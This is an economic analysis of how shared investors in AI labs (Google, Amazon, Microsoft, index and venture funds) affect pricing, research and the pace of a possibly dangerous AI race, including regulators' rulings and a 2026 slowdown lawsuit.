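With $\lambda$ at 0.134, the price is 0.349, which is 4.7 percent higher than the 0.333 under separate ownership. Google's output falls by 9.4 percent, but Anthropic's rises by 4.7 percent because it takes some of the business that Google gives up. If both firms had a weight of 0.134, the price would be 0.362, or 8.6 percent higher than under separate ownership. Adding a third, independent lab such as OpenAI to the one-sided case cuts the increase to about 3.5 percent. Real AI markets do not work like this model, in which products are identical and firms choose quantities, but as a rough guide to scale, it suggests that a one-sided stake of this size should have a modest effect.

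Common ownership may also redirect competition more than reduce it. Google loses nothing on its shares when it takes a customer from OpenAI, but when it takes one from Anthropic, it loses 13.4 cents per dollar of Anthropic's lost profit. Microsoft has more reason to go after Anthropic's customers, because its weight is about 0.23 on OpenAI's profits and not much above 0.01 on Anthropic's.

Even the 0.134 figure is based on the assumption that the people who price Gemini take the Anthropic shares into account, and they may not. Alphabet, Google's parent, has reported an unrealised gain of $117 billion on its stake. Its top executives must be aware of that, but a sales manager with a Gemini target has little reason to think about it.

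Index funds could give Anthropic a positive weight on Google, now that its Class A shares trade publicly. Suppose its founders own 10 percent of the company and have a control weight of 0.5, while index funds own 5 percent of Anthropic and 15 percent of Google and have a control weight of 0.05. If nobody else has any influence, Anthropic's profit weight on Google is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.15}{0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.05 \times 0.05} \approx 0.14$$

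These holdings are invented, but they show that a small amount of influence could produce a weight as large as Google's. If the founders ignore the funds, the weight is 0. That assumption seems closer to the truth at a company where the founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes and a trust picks most of the board.

The funds may not want softer competition, because they also own thousands of companies that buy AI services. Azar and Vives's work on airlines suggests that such holdings strengthen competition. The venture funds are less diversified, so this objection applies less to them. Some are also more committed to one lab. Bloomberg's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) reports that Altimeter Capital had called OpenAI its biggest bet ever before it prepared to put more than $200 million into Anthropic.

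### Cloud contracts, resale fees and information

The stakes come with commercial contracts that may matter more than the shares. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110.0 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the computing capacity, according to Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). The Google commitment runs to 2033 and the Amazon one to 2036. OpenAI has committed to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's Azure cloud. According to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026), Anthropic can leave each of its three contracts if the supplier doesn't fix a serious breach, while most of OpenAI's contracts have no disclosed exit terms.

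These commitments make it expensive to switch suppliers, which strengthens the clouds' bargaining position. But Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity, so using it costs little extra and Anthropic has good reason to cut prices rather than leave chips idle. Google's funding terms also encourage growth, which suggests that Google does not want Anthropic to compete less. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its investment to revenue targets, though Anthropic blacked out the targets.

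Resale fees, like shares, weaken the cloud companies' incentive to take customers from Anthropic. Many customers buy Claude through an Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud account, and the cloud company keeps a cut. Such sales made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. Suppose a customer pays $100 for Claude through Google's cloud, Google keeps $20, and Anthropic makes $30 in profit. If the customer switches to Gemini, Google loses the $20 fee and about $4 on its shares. In this example the lost fee is about five times the loss on the shares, so selling the stake would remove only a small part of Google's reason to compete less hard.

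Microsoft has a similar reason to want OpenAI to do well. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total. At the restructuring, Microsoft also kept a right to 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue, whether or not OpenAI makes a profit.

Anthropic says in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that the resulting conflicts are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". It also warns that these companies may prioritize their own computing needs or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". This warning could apply to Amazon, which has stakes in both labs and contracts worth $248 billion with them.

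According to the prospectus, the resale arrangements also let the cloud providers see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms on their platforms. Google could use that information to undercut Claude, which would be good for customers at first. It could also use it to price Gemini just below Claude when it might otherwise have charged much less. Companies list possible harms in prospectuses partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so although these warnings are good evidence that the conflicts exist, they are weak evidence that anyone has exploited them.

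Shared directors would be a more direct channel, but the known overlap is indirect. Adebayo Ogunlesi, a senior executive at BlackRock, sits on OpenAI's board, and funds affiliated with BlackRock invested in Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026 (Intelligibberish, *VCs Abandon Loyalty, Bet on Both OpenAI and Anthropic Simultaneously*, 2026). Ogunlesi is not an Anthropic director, and the funds hold the shares for their clients.

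Investors also have interests that these calculations don't capture, so their shareholdings alone may not predict their behaviour. In June 2026 Amazon's chief executive raised security concerns about Anthropic's models with US officials. Restrictions on those models could have cut the value of Amazon's largest AI investment, so raising that value was probably not the aim. Amazon may have been worried about its own systems and cloud customers, or about security more generally. It also sells competing models.

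### What the authorities decided

Competition authorities have examined these deals several times, mostly without ruling on whether they weaken competition. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry in January 2024 under Lina Khan, then its chair. A year later, its staff reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had gained rights to a share of profits or revenue, some rights to be consulted, and access to sensitive technical and business information. The labs had to spend much of the investment on their investors' clouds. The staff warned that the partnerships could make switching clouds harder and limit other firms' access to chips and engineers, but did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. Khan said in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that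 had worried regulators.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority examined the same three partnerships and decided it could not review any of them as a merger. In September 2024 it found that Anthropic's British sales were too small for the Amazon deal to qualify, and that the two companies' combined share of any market was too low. In November it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. Its March 2025 decision on Microsoft and OpenAI was closer. The authority thought Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained control.

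All three decisions were about jurisdiction. The reason given for Amazon, Anthropic's size, is already out of date. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so its size would probably not keep a new deal out of review. The finding on Google should hold for longer, because Google still has no vote. But the incentive described in the theory affects how Google itself competes, and a test of influence over Anthropic does not cover that.

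The US Justice Department came closest to breaking these ownership links in November 2024, when it proposed making Google sell its stakes in AI companies. A court had already ruled that Google illegally monopolised internet search. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would lower its value and make it harder to raise money. In March 2025 the department dropped the proposal and asked only for advance notice of future AI investments.

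### Rivalry in late 2026

The labs still appear to be competing. OpenAI's growth sped up after it launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and by early November it had also released GPT-6 Astra and a specialised cybersecurity version. By then its revenue was running at $50 billion a year, 77 percent more than a year earlier. Anthropic's revenue rose by 45 percent in the third quarter, but Mowshowitz considers that weak by the company's standards. He attributes it partly to customers' dislike of several Claude models and partly to Astra's quality. If he is right, customers switch quickly when a rival's model improves, which gives each lab a strong reason to keep releasing better ones.

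There is less evidence on prices. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 11 percent in the third quarter, which doesn't suggest a profitable cartel. But a lab that spends heavily on research can have a thin margin even if it charges customers far more than it costs to serve them. The rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic is also a weak test of cross-ownership, since neither is known to own shares in the other. The stakes should mainly affect how hard Google, Amazon and Microsoft compete.

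Evidence of rivalry alone cannot show what would have happened without the stakes. In the two-firm model, Google's holding raises the price from 0.333 to 0.349, while a monopolist would charge 0.5. Someone who saw only the 0.349 price would correctly conclude that the two firms were competing hard, even though the price is higher than it would be under separate ownership.

The stakes could also have increased competition, because Anthropic might have been a much weaker competitor without them. More than 20 investment firms turned it down early on, and Amazon and Google have since invested about $51 billion together. If nobody else would have supplied that money on similar terms, the investments may have added more competition by financing a rival than they removed by weakening the two companies' own incentives to compete. Other investors were eager to buy by 2026, so this argument is stronger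 for the early investments than for the $10 billion of shares that Google bought at the listing.

A better test would compare how hard Google competes for customers choosing between Gemini and Claude with how hard it competes for those choosing between Gemini and OpenAI's models. If Google's stake in Anthropic softens competition, Google should offer smaller discounts to the first group, and the gap should have widened as the stake grew. Google also earns resale fees and cloud revenue from Anthropic, so a researcher would still have to separate the effect of the shares from that of the contracts.

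## Do shared investors slow the AI race or speed it up?

AI labs compete mostly by releasing better models, so shared owners' effect on research could matter more than their effect on prices. In economic theory, shared ownership can either slow research or speed it up. One firm's research takes customers from its rivals, which hurts an investor who also owns shares in those rivals. But the rivals may also learn from that research, and then the same investor gains.

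López and Vives (2016), in *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy*, put both effects into one model. Each of $n$ equal firms chooses how much to produce and how much to spend on research that lowers its costs. A dollar of research at one firm helps each rival as much as $\beta$ dollars of the rival's own. This spillover $\beta$ runs from 0, when rivals learn nothing, to 1, when they learn everything. If a firm puts the profit weight $\lambda$ on every rival, its gain from a little more research is

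$$\left[1 + \lambda\beta(n-1)\right] \times (\text{saving per unit}) \times (\text{units the firm produces})$$

A higher $\lambda$ raises the bracket, because the firm now counts part of what its rivals save. It also lowers the last term, because firms that compete less produce fewer units, so a saving on each unit is worth less. With three firms and linear demand, a higher $\lambda$ increases research if the spillover $\beta$ is above 0.25 and reduces it if $\beta$ is below. Total output rises only if the spillover is larger still, so at spillovers in between, shared ownership increases research but reduces output.

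Spillovers between firms generally seem to be above that threshold. Vives (2020), in *Common ownership, market power, and innovation*, cites an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the average spillover among US companies. Economists usually count extra research as a benefit, but in a race towards a dangerous technology it would mean developing that technology sooner.

Antón, Ederer and colleagues (2024), the same four economists who studied executives' pay, tested this on US public companies in *Innovation*. They used patents to measure how similar each pair of firms was in technology, and company filings to measure how similar they were in products. Innovation was higher where shared owners linked firms with similar technology and lower where they linked firms with similar products. The two effects roughly cancelled out on average, and more common ownership went with more innovation at about half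 the firms and less at the other half. These are correlations, and when the economists used only the ownership changes from BlackRock's purchase of Barclays Global Investors, they found limited evidence of a causal effect on patents and none on research spending.

AI labs are close to each other in both technology and products, like IBM and Apple in that study. IBM and Apple's proximity was 0.64 in technology and 0.65 in products, compared with averages of 0.038 and 0.015. The theory predicts least about firms that are close in both. Labs learn from each other's products and hire each other's staff, but they keep many of their methods secret, and nobody has measured $\beta$ for them.

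### Lagging drug projects

Venture investors in drug startups are a closer comparison, because they often back competitors and decide who gets the next round of money. In *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency*, Taylor, Li and Liu (2023) studied how a startup responds after a competitor makes progress on a closely related drug, and whether sharing an investor changes that response. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, the sample covered 1,045 drug projects in the first phase of human trials, at 481 startups with 764 venture investors. Of these startups, 39 percent shared an investor with a close competitor.

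Drug startups that had fallen behind were less likely to advance their projects or raise venture money if they shared an investor with the leader. The shared investors also steered them towards other kinds of drug. In 2012 the venture firm NEA had invested in two Boston startups developing obesity drugs, Intarcia and Rhythm. Rhythm's drug reached phase 2 trials first. NEA then stopped funding Intarcia, which dropped its obesity drug and turned to diabetes.

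This is the best evidence that shared investors can reduce the number of competitors in a race, and some features of the AI industry should make the effect stronger. Taylor and colleagues found larger effects where research cost more and technologies were more alike. In an earlier abstract, Li, Liu and Taylor wrote that the anticompetitive effects were limited to cases such as markets with few competitors and investors with larger stakes.

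The comparison fails on the last condition. A drug startup that loses its main investor often cannot find another, but OpenAI and Anthropic have many other sources of money, and few of their 95 shared investors own enough to threaten either lab. Trial results also show clearly which drug is ahead, while the lead among AI models changes within months, so an investor who tried to cut off funding to the trailing lab might pick the wrong one.

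### The race as a model

In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early formal model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice*. In the model, several teams compete to build the first advanced AI, and each can improve its chances by skimping on safety. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if the winner's AI causes a disaster, and $1-e$ if a rival wins safely, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. Losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster when $e$ is 1, but when $e$ is 0 a team doesn't mind which team wins safely and has no reason to skimp on safety.

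A shared owner would lower enmity between labs. If a lab counts a fraction $\lambda$ of its rival's profit as its own, its enmity $e$ towards that rival is $1-\lambda$. Google's profit weight of 0.134 on Anthropic would lower its enmity towards Anthropic to 0.87 and leave it at 1 towards other labs.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) makes a similar point without a formal model. It lists five conditions that help competing labs develop AI responsibly. Shared stakes bear most directly on two: a lab loses less by being careful when others are not, and gains less by being careless when others are careful. But both papers are about incentives in general, and neither gives the size of stake needed to make a difference.

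*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Gan (2026), provides a model for working out whether shared investors slow the race or speed it up. The model covers a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to put into making its AI more capable. Going faster lets a lab realize its value sooner and improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all of them.

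Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly rates of catastrophe added up over the period. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which is a probability of about 11 percent. A racing lab will accept one more month of delay only if it reduces cumulative hazard by at least

$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

$N$ is the number of labs, and $r$ is the monthly discount rate, the rate at which a payoff loses value with each month of delay. The contest sensitivity $\kappa$ (kappa) measures how much a head start matters. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by $e^{\kappa}$, where $e$ is now the mathematical constant. The symbol $\pi$, which meant profit in the earlier formulas, is now the prize share, the part of the labs' total value that goes to the winner.

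The first term is $Nr$ because each lab bears only one $N$th of the danger that its own speed creates, but would bear the whole loss from its own delay. The second term reflects each lab's incentive to overtake the others. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent, $\kappa$ of 0.075 and $\pi$ of 0.5, the hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent. A common rule that set the same research share for all labs would lower the hurdle to $r$, or 0.25 percent, because no lab could get ahead and the labs together would take all of the danger into account.

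In Gan's calibration, the three racing labs finish the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 6 percent. These numbers are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set $\kappa$ so that racing labs would put half of their computing power into research. The 8.3 percent is therefore how strong the pull of speed must be if labs race that hard, and it isn't evidence that they do. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead, the 8.3 percent falls to 1.7 percent.

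### Adding the profit weight

Gan's labs have separate owners. The following extension is not in that paper. Suppose each lab maximises its own payoff plus $\lambda$ times the payoff of every rival. At equal research shares, the hurdle becomes

$$\frac{Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi(1-\lambda)}{1 + \lambda(N-1)}$$

When labs share investors, a lab gains less from beating its rivals, because it counts part of any prize it takes from them as its own loss. It also gives more weight to the danger it creates, because a catastrophe would also destroy its rivals' value, which it now cares about.

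| Weight on every rival | Gain from speed (top) | Danger counted (bottom) | Hurdle, percent a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.25 | 1.0 | 8.25 |
| 0.1 | 7.50 | 1.2 | 6.25 |
| 0.5 | 4.50 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 3.0 | 0.25 |

At a weight of 1, the labs behave as if merged, and the hurdle equals that of the common rule. Even a weight of 0.1 lowers the hurdle by about a quarter, or by about a fifth in the calibration with the lower chance of catastrophe. A weight of about 0.19 would lower it to 5.0 percent, the same as Gan's figure for a race between only two labs. At that level, the labs put 11 percent of their computing power into research instead of 50, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent instead of 75.

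But no known ownership structure gives every lab a weight on every other. The clearest case is Google's one-sided weight of 0.134 on Anthropic. If one lab puts weight $\lambda$ on one rival and nothing on the others, its hurdle at equal research shares is

$$\frac{Nr + \kappa\pi(N-1-\lambda)}{1+\lambda}$$

For Google this is about 6.8 percent. OpenAI's and Anthropic's hurdles stay at 8.3, because their own weights on rivals are about 0.

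In Gan's baseline, rivals do not react when one lab slows down slightly. Gan also calculates the effect of a large slowdown, in which one lab cuts its research to the level of the common rule. The other two then cut theirs only part of the way, from 50 to 35 percent of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That drop is just over a quarter of the drop when all three labs follow the rule. Google's stake in Anthropic would have a much smaller effect, and only if the people who set Google DeepMind's research budget consider the Anthropic shares at all.

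### Investors who gain from speed

Some of the labs' shareholders make more money when the labs race. Suppose a slower pace lets OpenAI spend $10 billion less on chips, on which Nvidia would have earned $5 billion. Nvidia's stake of about 4 percent gives it $0.4 billion of OpenAI's saving, so it is still $4.6 billion worse off. Google and Amazon are in a similar position as sellers of computing power. Long contracts with the labs protect these sellers for some years, but the size of the next contracts depends on how fast the labs grow.

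Gan's model leaves out this effect on suppliers. In the model, computing power grows at a fixed rate whatever the labs do, and a lab that slows its research uses the spare chips to serve customers. If that is realistic, suppliers would lose less from a slowdown than the Nvidia example implies. But labs that expected a slower race would probably order fewer chips.

Investors also affect how many labs there are. Eldar and Grennan (2019), in *Common Venture Capital Investors and Startup Growth*, studied changes in US law that let investors hold stakes in conflicting businesses with less legal risk. Venture firms then made more investments within the same industry, and startups that shared an investor with others in their industry raised more capital. Leccese also finds that startups raise more capital when an investor funds them after backing a competitor, though the competitor funded first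 often does worse.

These results can be reconciled with the drug study if a shared investor brings more startups into an industry and later stops funding some of those that fall behind. In AI, only the first step has clearly happened, for example when Amazon and Google financed Anthropic.

In Gan's main version, an extra lab makes the others race harder, and the hurdle rises from 5.0 percent with two labs to 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four. To bring four labs back to 8.3 percent, all of them would need a weight of about 0.07 on every rival, which is small but more than OpenAI or Anthropic appears to have. This result depends on holding the industry's total hazard fixed as labs join. In another version, each new lab adds its own hazard, and the hurdle barely changes, from 8.3 percent with three labs to 8.0 with four. Total danger still rises in Gan's calibrated cases because more labs could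 cause a catastrophe.

Overall, shared investors probably speed up the race. To slow it, Google's managers would have to give up a lead for the sake of a minority stake, while the labs get the money and chips whatever anyone thinks about rivals' profits.

### Would diversified owners prevent a catastrophe?

A more hopeful argument is based on investors' holdings outside the AI industry. In *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020), the law professor Madison Condon argued that investors who own shares across the whole economy should want companies to stop harming one another. Her main example was climate change. An oil company's emissions damage other companies in the same portfolio, so a diversified investor may gain by making the oil company pollute less, even if the oil company's shares fall.

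In theory, shared ownership can give an investor a strong financial reason to oppose an AI race. Suppose a fund owns 5 percent of a lab worth $1 trillion and 5 percent of other companies worth $60 trillion. Suppose also that racing would raise the lab's value by 10 percent but add a 1 percent chance of a disaster that halves the value of those other companies. The fund would gain $5 billion on the lab and lose an expected $15 billion on the rest, while an investor who owned only the lab would want it to race.

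The result in this example depends on how faster AI affects the other companies. If it raised their value by just half a percent, the fund would gain $15 billion, which would cancel the expected loss, and the fund would favour racing too. Diversified investors own companies that buy AI as well as companies that an accident would hurt, so Condon's reasoning can justify either speed or caution. Their preference will depend on how likely they think a catastrophe is.

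Limited liability weakens the argument further, because a shareholder can lose only the value of its shares. Diversification partly offsets this, since a fund that owns the whole market has far more to lose than a fund that owns one lab. But once a disaster is bad enough to wipe out the portfolio, the fund has nothing more to lose if it gets worse. If the disaster could kill everyone, investors already have the strongest personal reason to avoid it, whatever shares they own.

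Many of the people at risk own no shares. Askell and colleagues argue that companies in general invest too little in preventing harm to people who are not their customers, because the companies do not bear the cost of that harm. Diversified ownership corrects this only for harm to other companies in the portfolio. Gan's common rule has the same gap because it maximises the labs' joint value and leaves out everyone else's losses. Even labs that put full weight on each other's profits would therefore take more risk than the public might accept.

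The owners with the broadest portfolios have little power over Anthropic or OpenAI. Index funds have more say at the big technology companies, but the states in the coal case are suing over the kind of pressure Condon described. So a fund's lawyers would probably be nervous about a campaign to make several AI labs slow down together.

### Pacing by agreement

In September 2026 the labs began to discuss the pace of development openly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that some safety conversations between labs would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would not wait for one. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

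On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in *Buist v. Anthropic*, alleging that the companies unlawfully agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, and that it describes the deal as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The complaint does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs want triple damages and an injunction.

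The case rests on section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. Section 1 would not apply if a lab slowed down only because its owners also held shares in its rivals, since that requires no agreement. A plaintiff would instead have to challenge the shareholdings themselves under section 7 of the Clayton Act. Unusually, Google is a defendant that also owns part of another defendant, Anthropic. That stake reduces Google's financial risk in a joint slowdown, because Google would recover some of its losses if Anthropic pulled ahead. However, the public statements that Stan describes came from the labs' own executives, not outside investors.

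The labs have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad legal exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that the companies want protection from competitors. The request is mild evidence that shared ownership has not slowed the labs much, because labs that already cared about each other's profits would have less need for an agreement.

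On 29 September six companies joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and the chip designer Nvidia. They promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit speed. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much from going faster. If all three labs in Gan's model raised safety spending from 5 to 25 percent of their computing power, they would race harder, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 percent. With the same safety spending under a common rule, the chance would be 4 percent.

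Two of the signatories, Google and Nvidia, own shares in other signatories, but that alone doesn't show that they signed as investors. Google also develops its own models, and Nvidia lost no chip sales by signing because the accord doesn't limit the pace of AI development.

Anthropic went further on its own. On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He cited security and alignment (making the model behave as intended). The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. There is no known evidence that a shareholder asked for the delay, and the largest outside holders, Amazon and Google, generally have no vote.
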